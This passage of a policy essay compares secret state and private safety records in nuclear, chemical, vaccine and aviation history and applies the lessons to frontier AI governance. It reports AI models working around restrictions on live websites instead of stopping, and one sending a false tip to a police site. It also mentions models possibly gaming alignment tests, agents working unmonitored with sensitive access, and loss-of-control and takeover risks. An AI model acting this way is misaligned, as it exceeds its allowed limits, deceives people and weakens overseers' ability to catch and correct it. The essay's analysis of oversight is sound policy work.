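Secret programmes hid accidents, and some may never become known. Openness, by contrast, can make a plant look more dangerous than it is. Bizet (2017) studied the effect of local monitoring on France's nuclear power stations, which all belong to the state-controlled company EDF. Closer monitoring made managers report more of the incidents they were required to report, but it didn't make them run the plants more carefully. Judged by reports alone, the closely monitored plants would have seemed more dangerous than the others.

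Many of the secret plants did their worst damage in the 1940s and 1950s, when some private companies behaved just as badly. One of those companies, the Chisso Corporation, is a fairer comparison for Mayak's pollution of the Techa River than a modern power company. For decades Chisso discharged mercury into Minamata Bay in southern Japan, where local people ate the fish. In 1959 a company doctor found that the factory's waste gave cats the same disease that was crippling residents. Managers stopped his experiments and concealed the result, and the discharges continued until 1968. Japanese officials have recognised more than 2,200 victims.

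With those warnings, the main cases can be sorted by who ran them and how much outsiders could find out:

| | Mostly hidden from neighbours and outside experts | Mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| State | Hanford, Mayak, Sverdlovsk, Soviet naval reactors and Chernobyl (bad); American naval reactors, which kept their designs secret but published radiation figures (good) | Apollo and the space shuttle (mixed); French nuclear power (good) |
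| Private | Minamata and Bhopal (bad) | Polio vaccine (bad in 1955, good since); American nuclear power (one meltdown); American airlines (good) |

Fukushima falls between the two private boxes, because its owner had a public regulator but was slow to share bad news. Apart from the naval reactors, the good records are all in the open column. Both rows contain good and bad records, so ownership seems to matter less than openness, although a different choice of cases could change this conclusion.

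### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear power allows the closest comparison, because states and private companies have run similar machines at the same time. The amount of iodine-131 released is a rough common measure of how badly things went:

| Source | Who ran it | Iodine-131 released (curies) |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private company | About 15 |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | British state | 20,000 to 50,000 |
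| Hanford, whole history | Contractors for the American state | 740,000 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Private company | Roughly 3 to 14 million |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | About 48 million |

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the thick concrete building around the reactor kept in almost all the radioactive iodine.

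The same accident had nearly happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A valve stuck open and the operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never went out. So a private company in a fairly open industry also failed to tell others about a near miss.

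The response to the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island was very different from the responses to the accidents at Mayak and Windscale. President Carter appointed a commission that questioned witnesses in public and published its report that October. The power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which visits plants, circulates reports of faults and accredits training. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The companies had a selfish reason to cooperate, because another meltdown at any one of them could have ruined them all.

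David and colleagues then tested whether the plants had improved. They estimated the risk of an unexpected shutdown from 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors between 1976 and 1991. The average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91 than in the years before the accident. The reactors with the worst records improved most.

Every reactor went through the reforms, so the study can't separate the effect of INPO from that of tougher government regulation or experience. The regulator probably mattered a lot. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

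Japan's regulator was much weaker. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Its managers doubted the figure, asked a society of engineers to study it, and didn't build a higher wall in the meantime. They gave the figure to the regulator four days before the disaster. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary commission blamed the disaster on collusion between the company, the regulators and the government. More than 150,000 people left their homes. The strain of the evacuation contributed to over 2,000 deaths, while radiation has killed very few people, if any.

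TEPCO was close to being a regional monopoly, so Fukushima is weak evidence about competition. It also doesn't show that private owners always cut corners. Another private utility, Tohoku Electric, had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima, and it shut down safely.

### Did secrecy cause Chernobyl?

Chernobyl was a civilian power plant, but people often blame its explosion on the secrecy of the Soviet weapons programme. They point out that its type of reactor, the RBMK, descended from the reactors that made Soviet plutonium. In 1975 an RBMK near Leningrad had an accident that damaged its core, and the authorities kept the details from staff at other plants. On this view, the operators at Chernobyl destroyed their reactor because nobody had told them how it could fail.

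The reactor's design certainly put the operators at risk. Each control rod in an RBMK had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so this increased the power there for a few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. Boiling could also raise the power, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, and this effect grew stronger as operators withdrew more rods.

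The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods to stay in the core. The operators thought this rule was only for keeping the power evenly spread. The equipment that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer. During a test in the early hours of 26 April 1986, the operators let the number fall far below the minimum. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

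The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the revised international report usually known as INSAG-7, supports part of the argument about secrecy. It blames poor communication between designers, operators and regulators, and says the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, which were public. But it reports that engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and that the chief designer had told the other RBMK plants. He promised to change the design and to limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but neither happened. People widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and "apparently the matter was forgotten".

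Secrecy therefore can't explain the whole failure. Unlike Babcock & Wilcox's customers, the plants had received a warning, but nobody with authority made sure that anyone acted on it. Saving money may also have played a part. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, analysts speculated that Soviet officials had knowingly given up some safety to keep running costs down. A state monopoly can have the same reason to economise as a company.

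The accident's aftermath is better evidence against secrecy. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts data about the accident and blamed the operators. Western analysts found that this explanation didn't fully account for the power surge, and publicly suggested the control rods as another cause. Soviet experts admitted the rods' effect in 1987. Outsiders had quickly found a flaw that insiders had known about for three years and not fixed. They might have found it before the accident if they had had the data.

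The first report by international advisers, in 1986, accepted the Soviet account as plausible. It repeated, for example, the claim that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, when no such rule existed. Matthew Meselson made a similar mistake about Sverdlovsk, for much the same reason. In a later statement quoted by IChemE, Valery Legasov, who had presented the Soviet account in Vienna, called the accident the "inevitable apotheosis" of the Soviet economic system and blamed neglect by the designers.

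Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl explosion, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within a few months. Officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat and didn't quickly stop people from drinking contaminated milk, a danger that had been public knowledge since Windscale. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, many of them caused by radioactive iodine. Most of the cancers were treatable. The World Health Organization has estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people.

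### A vaccine and a pesticide

American companies raced to supply Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the government licensed on 12 April 1955. Salk killed the poliovirus with formaldehyde, measured how quickly the live virus disappeared, and assumed that the rate would stay the same even when too little remained for tests to detect. On that assumption, treating the virus for long enough would leave about one live particle in 100 million doses. At Cutter Laboratories in California, clumps of material protected some of the virus from the formaldehyde, and two batches totalling 120,000 doses contained live polio.

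About 40,000 children had a mild form of the disease. Another 51 were permanently paralysed, and five died. The vaccinated children also infected relatives and neighbours, of whom 113 were paralysed and five died.

The regulators had also hurried, approving the licences in an afternoon. They had dropped a rule that required companies to produce several safe batches in a row, so Cutter didn't have to tell them that it had found live virus in several batches and thrown them away. A government scientist, Bernice Eddy, had warned her superiors in 1954 that samples of Cutter's vaccine paralysed monkeys, but they didn't stop the programme.

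The response was far quicker than the one at Sverdlovsk. Doctors knew which vaccine their patients had received, and Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, 15 days after it was licensed. The government suspended all polio vaccination in early May, inspected every manufacturer and required better filtering and testing. Manufacturers have since supplied the killed vaccine to hundreds of millions of people without another such accident.

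People living near the pesticide factory in Bhopal, in central India, knew as little about the danger as those downwind of the anthrax plant. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid used to make pesticide, and about 40 tonnes of gas escaped over the city. The American company Union Carbide held just over half the shares in Union Carbide India, which owned the factory. The factory was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. They had turned off the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cold. The flare tower, which could have burned off some of the gas, was out of service, and the scrubber meant to neutralise the gas failed to stop the leak. Union Carbide blames a saboteur for the water, but sabotage wouldn't excuse the state of the safety equipment.

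The Indian authorities confirmed 3,787 deaths from the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, and estimates that include later deaths reach 15,000 or more. Doctors treating the victims didn't know what the gas was or how to treat its effects. In 1989 Union Carbide settled all claims for $470 million. Officials eventually recognised more than half a million victims, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 each. This supports Haydn Belfield's complaint that companies don't pay for all the harm they cause.

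Chemical companies responded with a safety code called Responsible Care. Unlike INPO, it had no independent inspectors at first and no serious punishment for members who ignored it. In 2000 the researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members were cutting their pollution more slowly than comparable companies that hadn't joined. So a shared safety code doesn't necessarily make competing companies safer.

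### Why rival airlines share their mistakes

Competition between airlines once held back learning as well. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported it through a confidential company scheme, and United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA jet made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

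In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, began funding a reporting system for the whole industry. It asked NASA to run the system, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake usually avoids a penalty. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled data recorded by their aircraft. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data so that each airline can compare itself with the others without being able to identify them.

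In the late 1990s, a joint group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators set out to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80 per cent in ten years. It reports that it achieved 83 per cent. From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Airlines can share safety data and still compete on fares and routes, and they have a reason to share it because a crash can put people off flying altogether.

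Manufacturers have been less open. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a race to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it left a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees, so the company was partly regulating itself. The system contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the system, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying.

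Sharing data helps only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA's data contained 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years.

### Ownership and competition in the statistics

Comparing large numbers of ordinary facilities can avoid the problem of famous cases. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same job under the same American laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The comparisons adjust for factors including the size or type of facility, the local population and earlier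 violations.

Public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules in a given year, and 20 per cent more likely to be serious violators. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones and 29 per cent more testing and reporting violations. Regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the rules.

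Konisky and Teodoro think public managers have more trouble complying with regulations because they need political approval to spend money, and that regulators have less power over them. A fine on a public body falls on taxpayers, and the Environmental Protection Agency can't threaten to close the Navy. Public bodies can also ask politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered species, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

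The differences are small in absolute terms. A 9 per cent increase in air pollution violations means about one more violator a year for every 100 facilities, and the effect wasn't statistically significant when the researchers included every type of facility. Most of the public facilities also belonged to local governments, not to anything like a national weapons agency. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said privatisation could be a solution but was not the only one, and suggested giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help. Still, the study supports the fear that governments regulate their own facilities too leniently, even where no military secrets are involved.

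For nuclear power there is better evidence about competition than about ownership. American states began to open their electricity markets in the late 1990s, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how the two groups changed:

effect of the sale = (change at the reactors sold) − (change at the reactors not sold)

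This removes any trend that affected every reactor, such as better equipment. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity. In a shorter account of the work, Hausman (2014) reports fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation doses for workers, but says the individual estimates are imprecise. Her explanation is that a competitive owner loses a great deal of money whenever its reactor is shut, while a utility with regulated prices could pass more of its costs on to customers.

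The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that competition made the reactors less safe.

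Nearly all the reactors in this comparison were private both before and after the sales, so the result doesn't show how companies compare with governments. David and colleagues' figures for the 1970s allow a rough comparison. Public bodies ran six of the 47 reactors in that data. The Tennessee Valley Authority's two reactors shut down unexpectedly at about 1.8 times the average rate, while two public reactors in Nebraska did so at 0.5 and 0.7 times the average. Together, the six shut down unexpectedly about 9 per cent more often than average, a difference that could easily be chance.

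Both groups in Hausman's study also had the same strict regulator. She says her explanation depends on a regulator able to close an unsafe plant, since owners wouldn't have to pay for all the damage from a catastrophe. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some further evidence that regulation helps. American reactors whose operating-licence reviews took 1 per cent longer went on to report about 0.4 per cent fewer safety incidents. The reviewers' questions may have made the plants safer, but the companies with long reviews may also have differed in other ways.

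### What ordinary accidents can't show

None of these studies measured catastrophes, because there were too few to measure. Suppose that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down each year, and that competition doubles it. About 50 reactors changed hands, which makes 500 reactor-years in a decade. The chance of seeing no meltdown in that time would be:

e^(−500 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 95 per cent without the extra risk

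e^(−500 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 90 per cent with it

A decade without a meltdown is the most likely outcome whether or not the risk has doubled, so researchers can't tell from meltdowns alone whether it has. They instead count small events and assume that plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a disaster.

Counts of minor incidents can fail to indicate the risk of a disaster. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's Unit 1 had the lowest risk of unplanned shutdowns among the 47 reactors that David and colleagues studied. It stood beside the reactor that melted down and had the same owner. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people, managers were on board to celebrate seven years without a serious injury. Counting falls and unplanned shutdowns is useful if disasters come from the same weaknesses, but a rare combination of faults may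 not show up in these counts beforehand.

Near misses are more informative, because they can show how a disaster would happen, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did. Airlines have thousands of them to study each year. Even so, the airlines, the vaccine makers and the American nuclear industry all introduced their most important reforms after accidents that they and their customers could survive. Their records are therefore weak evidence about what competing companies would do if the first serious accident could be impossible to recover from.

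## How far the record applies to AI projects

Some writers think AI is too unlike a bomb or a reactor for either supporters or critics of a single AGI project to rely much on this history. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. These analogies are popular in Washington. For example, in February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the race to build advanced AI "Manhattan Project 2".

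### The case against the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collects the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. States controlled nuclear development early on, but private companies lead in AI. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it is developing fast and unpredictably.

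In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) says that greed and risky finance drive AI development. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, the way stopping the AI boom might. Public ownership wouldn't fully remove this pressure to keep going, because governments also suffer when markets crash.

The United States may also never centralize AGI development in one project. The Cairo Review predicts "soft nationalization", in which the labs stay in private hands while the government gains more and more control over them. The later stages would include classified work and government direction of some of the labs' computing capacity. The government would seize a lab only if this failed or a crisis struck, because a takeover would raise difficult constitutional and compensation questions. China's government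 has even less reason to seize its labs, since it can already steer them and a takeover might drive away their best researchers.

This is a good reason not to treat the Manhattan Project as a forecast. But soft nationalization could bring the secrecy that did so much harm to people outside the weapons programmes, while leaving the companies to race each other. The history of those programmes would then matter even without a merger.

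Hatz thinks the objections don't account for how researchers use nuclear history. Researchers often look to it for warnings, which don't require the two technologies to be alike. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have centralized dangerous nuclear work worldwide by giving an international body a monopoly on it. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and China could easily see an allied AGI project the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, list excessive secrecy among the reasons the plan failed, but they also warn that this history is a single case.

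### Local harm, known physics and stored weapons

The accidents at Hanford and Mayak did regional harm, so people elsewhere could study what went wrong. People who fear loss of control over AI think the first serious failure might leave nobody able to put things right. If so, the reforms that followed the loss of *Thresher* and the meltdown at Three Mile Island are poor models, since both came after a disaster. The history of near misses is more applicable, because AI developers have already had some. The most relevant part of the Three Mile Island story may be that Babcock & Wilcox never warned its other customers about the earlier near miss at Davis-Besse.

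The physics of the bomb was also much better understood than AI is now. Even under pessimistic assumptions, Hans Bethe and his colleagues calculated that burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it. AI researchers can't do anything similar. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that researchers have no established way to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to resist human control or take control themselves. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster.

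A small, secret group got the right answer about the atmosphere partly because it could calculate it. A similar group working on AGI would depend far more on judgement, so it would have more to gain from outside critics. But being unable to calculate the risk also weakens the remedy that worked best in the older programmes, a safety authority with the power to stop work. Admiral Rickover's engineers could work out how much radiation would pass through a shield, while an AGI safety board would have to rule on evidence that experts interpret differently. Its decision might therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. If the developers had to show that a model was safe, as some of the works in Hatz's review recommend, the board would often have to say no, but it could hardly ever stop anything if it had to show that the model was dangerous.

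Finally, governments keep nuclear weapons in guarded stores, while AI companies sell their models to millions of people. Gibbons quotes two experts who say nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of an AI capability. A customer might use a model to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and Hanford and Mayak posed no similar danger. A central project could reduce this danger if it released less.

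Wide use also helps people find faults. In 2026 the cloud provider Amazon Web Services reportedly warned officials about a way round the safeguards on Fable 5, a public Anthropic model. Outsiders can't find faults in a model they can't use, and access to the most capable models is often restricted for a time. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 risk report also covered two internal models. Because fewer outsiders can look for its faults, the most advanced AI is in this respect closer to a stored weapon than ordinary chatbots are.

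### Frontier labs by the same standards

It is safer to ask what made the older programmes careful or careless, and whether an AI project would work under the same conditions, than to infer what will happen in a data centre from the explosion of a waste tank. An engineer who expects to be punished for reporting a fault is less likely to report it, whether the fault is in an exhaust filter or a trained model. Outside review, delays in disclosure, pressure to hurry and the treatment of dissent matter for similar reasons, which aren't specific to nuclear work. These reasons also apply to companies, which are the main alternative to a government project.

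Frontier labs allow more outside review than Hanford did in the 1940s. Much of that review comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

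In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

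The review had some of the weakness of Matthew Meselson's early work on Sverdlovsk, because it relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that on 15 October the company announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis.

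Anthropic could still withhold evidence. On 5 November it let METR publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore have to take a lot on trust, although METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

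In the part it could publish, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

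Competition caused at least some of this secrecy, which supports the case for merging the labs. A single American project would have no domestic rivals to hide its methods from. But its leaders would still want to hide them from China, and the government could classify METR's conclusions as well as the evidence.

The labs usually disclose problems much sooner than the weapons programmes did. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described how its Claude models had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved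 murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did no harm. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Two months is very short compared with the four decades that Hanford's neighbours waited, but the comparison makes the labs look better than they should because it leaves out incidents that are still hidden, whose lag nobody can measure. A developer may not even know about its own failures. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers' protection against known chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers are automated filters that help to prevent misuse of its models. Anthropic did disclose the gap, as well as a case in which AI agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

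The evidence on hurry is mixed. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in 2026. This suggests that competing labs can sometimes be cautious without merging. But Anthropic also dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Critics see this as giving in to competitive pressure. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a "race to the top", in which a lab at the frontier shows others how to build AI responsibly. He says that Anthropic has accepted large commercial costs for safety, for example by delaying Mythos. His strategy gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the frontier, which limits how long it can wait while others continue.

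The best-known case of dissent in 2026 is disputed. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the Associated Press, the three also feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

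Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right. If employees believe the researchers, they may hesitate to speak to evaluators even if OpenAI is telling the truth. Still, the three researchers could tell the press their side, whereas a scientist who did the same about a classified project could go to prison.

Private AGI development is already partly secret, and the companies are racing each other. It falls well short of the openness that critics of a government project want, but it is still much more open than the Manhattan Project was.

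### What the US government is doing

The government is gaining influence over the labs without merging them. In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which supported lawful national-security uses of its models but ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review treats this as a dispute over who decides how the military may use a privately built model.

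The government later temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 because it believed users could bypass the model's safeguards. It published no evidence, and Anthropic said the problem was limited. Officials, the intelligence agencies and cloud providers seem to have improvised the procedure. So the government can sometimes interrupt a release, but no law specifies when it should do so or who can challenge the decision.

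Public ownership remains a possibility. President Trump has shown interest in government stakes in leading labs, and the government already holds one in the chip maker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. A government that owned shares in a lab would profit when the lab grew, and might then regulate it less strictly. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest without owning shares, because it needed the plutonium.

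On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", having met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). It will coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is also in charge. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump had not said what powers it would have or described any oversight, so it is too early to call it the start of a central project.

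Congress has been considering stronger outside review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

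Evaluators inside the companies could examine models before release, when outside users can't. If the government could also block a model, it would have something like the authority that made Rickover's reactors safe. But Rickover's office had decades of experience with reactors, while the new regulator would have to hire people who understood frontier AI, many of whom work for the labs. If the government later built its own AGI and exempted it from regulation, the regulator could also face the problem that Britain's nuclear inspectors had with Windscale.

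### How the lesson depends on the catastrophe

Accident records are relevant to loss of control over AI because that would probably begin with a technical failure that somebody missed or ignored. They have little to do with concentration of power, which could happen even if the AI worked perfectly. A more relevant fact for that danger is that wartime officials hid the atomic bomb project from most of Congress with the help of a few congressional leaders.

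The same feature of a project can therefore help with one catastrophe and make the other more likely:

| Feature of the project | Effect on loss of control | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers | Fewer chances of a fatal mistake, if the project is careful | Fewer rivals able to expose or resist an abuse |
| Tight security | Harder for a reckless state to steal the model | Harder for outsiders to notice a takeover |
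| Inspectors with security clearances | Useful if they can stop the work | Weak if they answer to the person abusing the project |
| Published safety evidence | More people can look for faults | More people can see how powerful the project has become |

The two lessons differ most on secret inspection. A small group of inspectors may be enough to prevent an accident, provided they understand the technology, can see everything and have the power to stop the work. The public doesn't need to know the details, just as it didn't need to know the design of American submarine reactors. But inspectors whom the president can dismiss offer little protection against a president who would misuse AGI. Congress, the courts and independent experts would need to know enough about the project to recognise the abuse, and have enough power to resist it.

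Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. In both cases one person makes a decision that could affect millions of people. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Centralization would take decisions about AGI away from several company heads, but it could give them all to one president unless the law required others to consent.

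In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, a private company, was able to refuse some military uses of its models and argue about them in public. A merger into a secret government project could remove that ability. Staff could still object or resign, but the government would already have the model.
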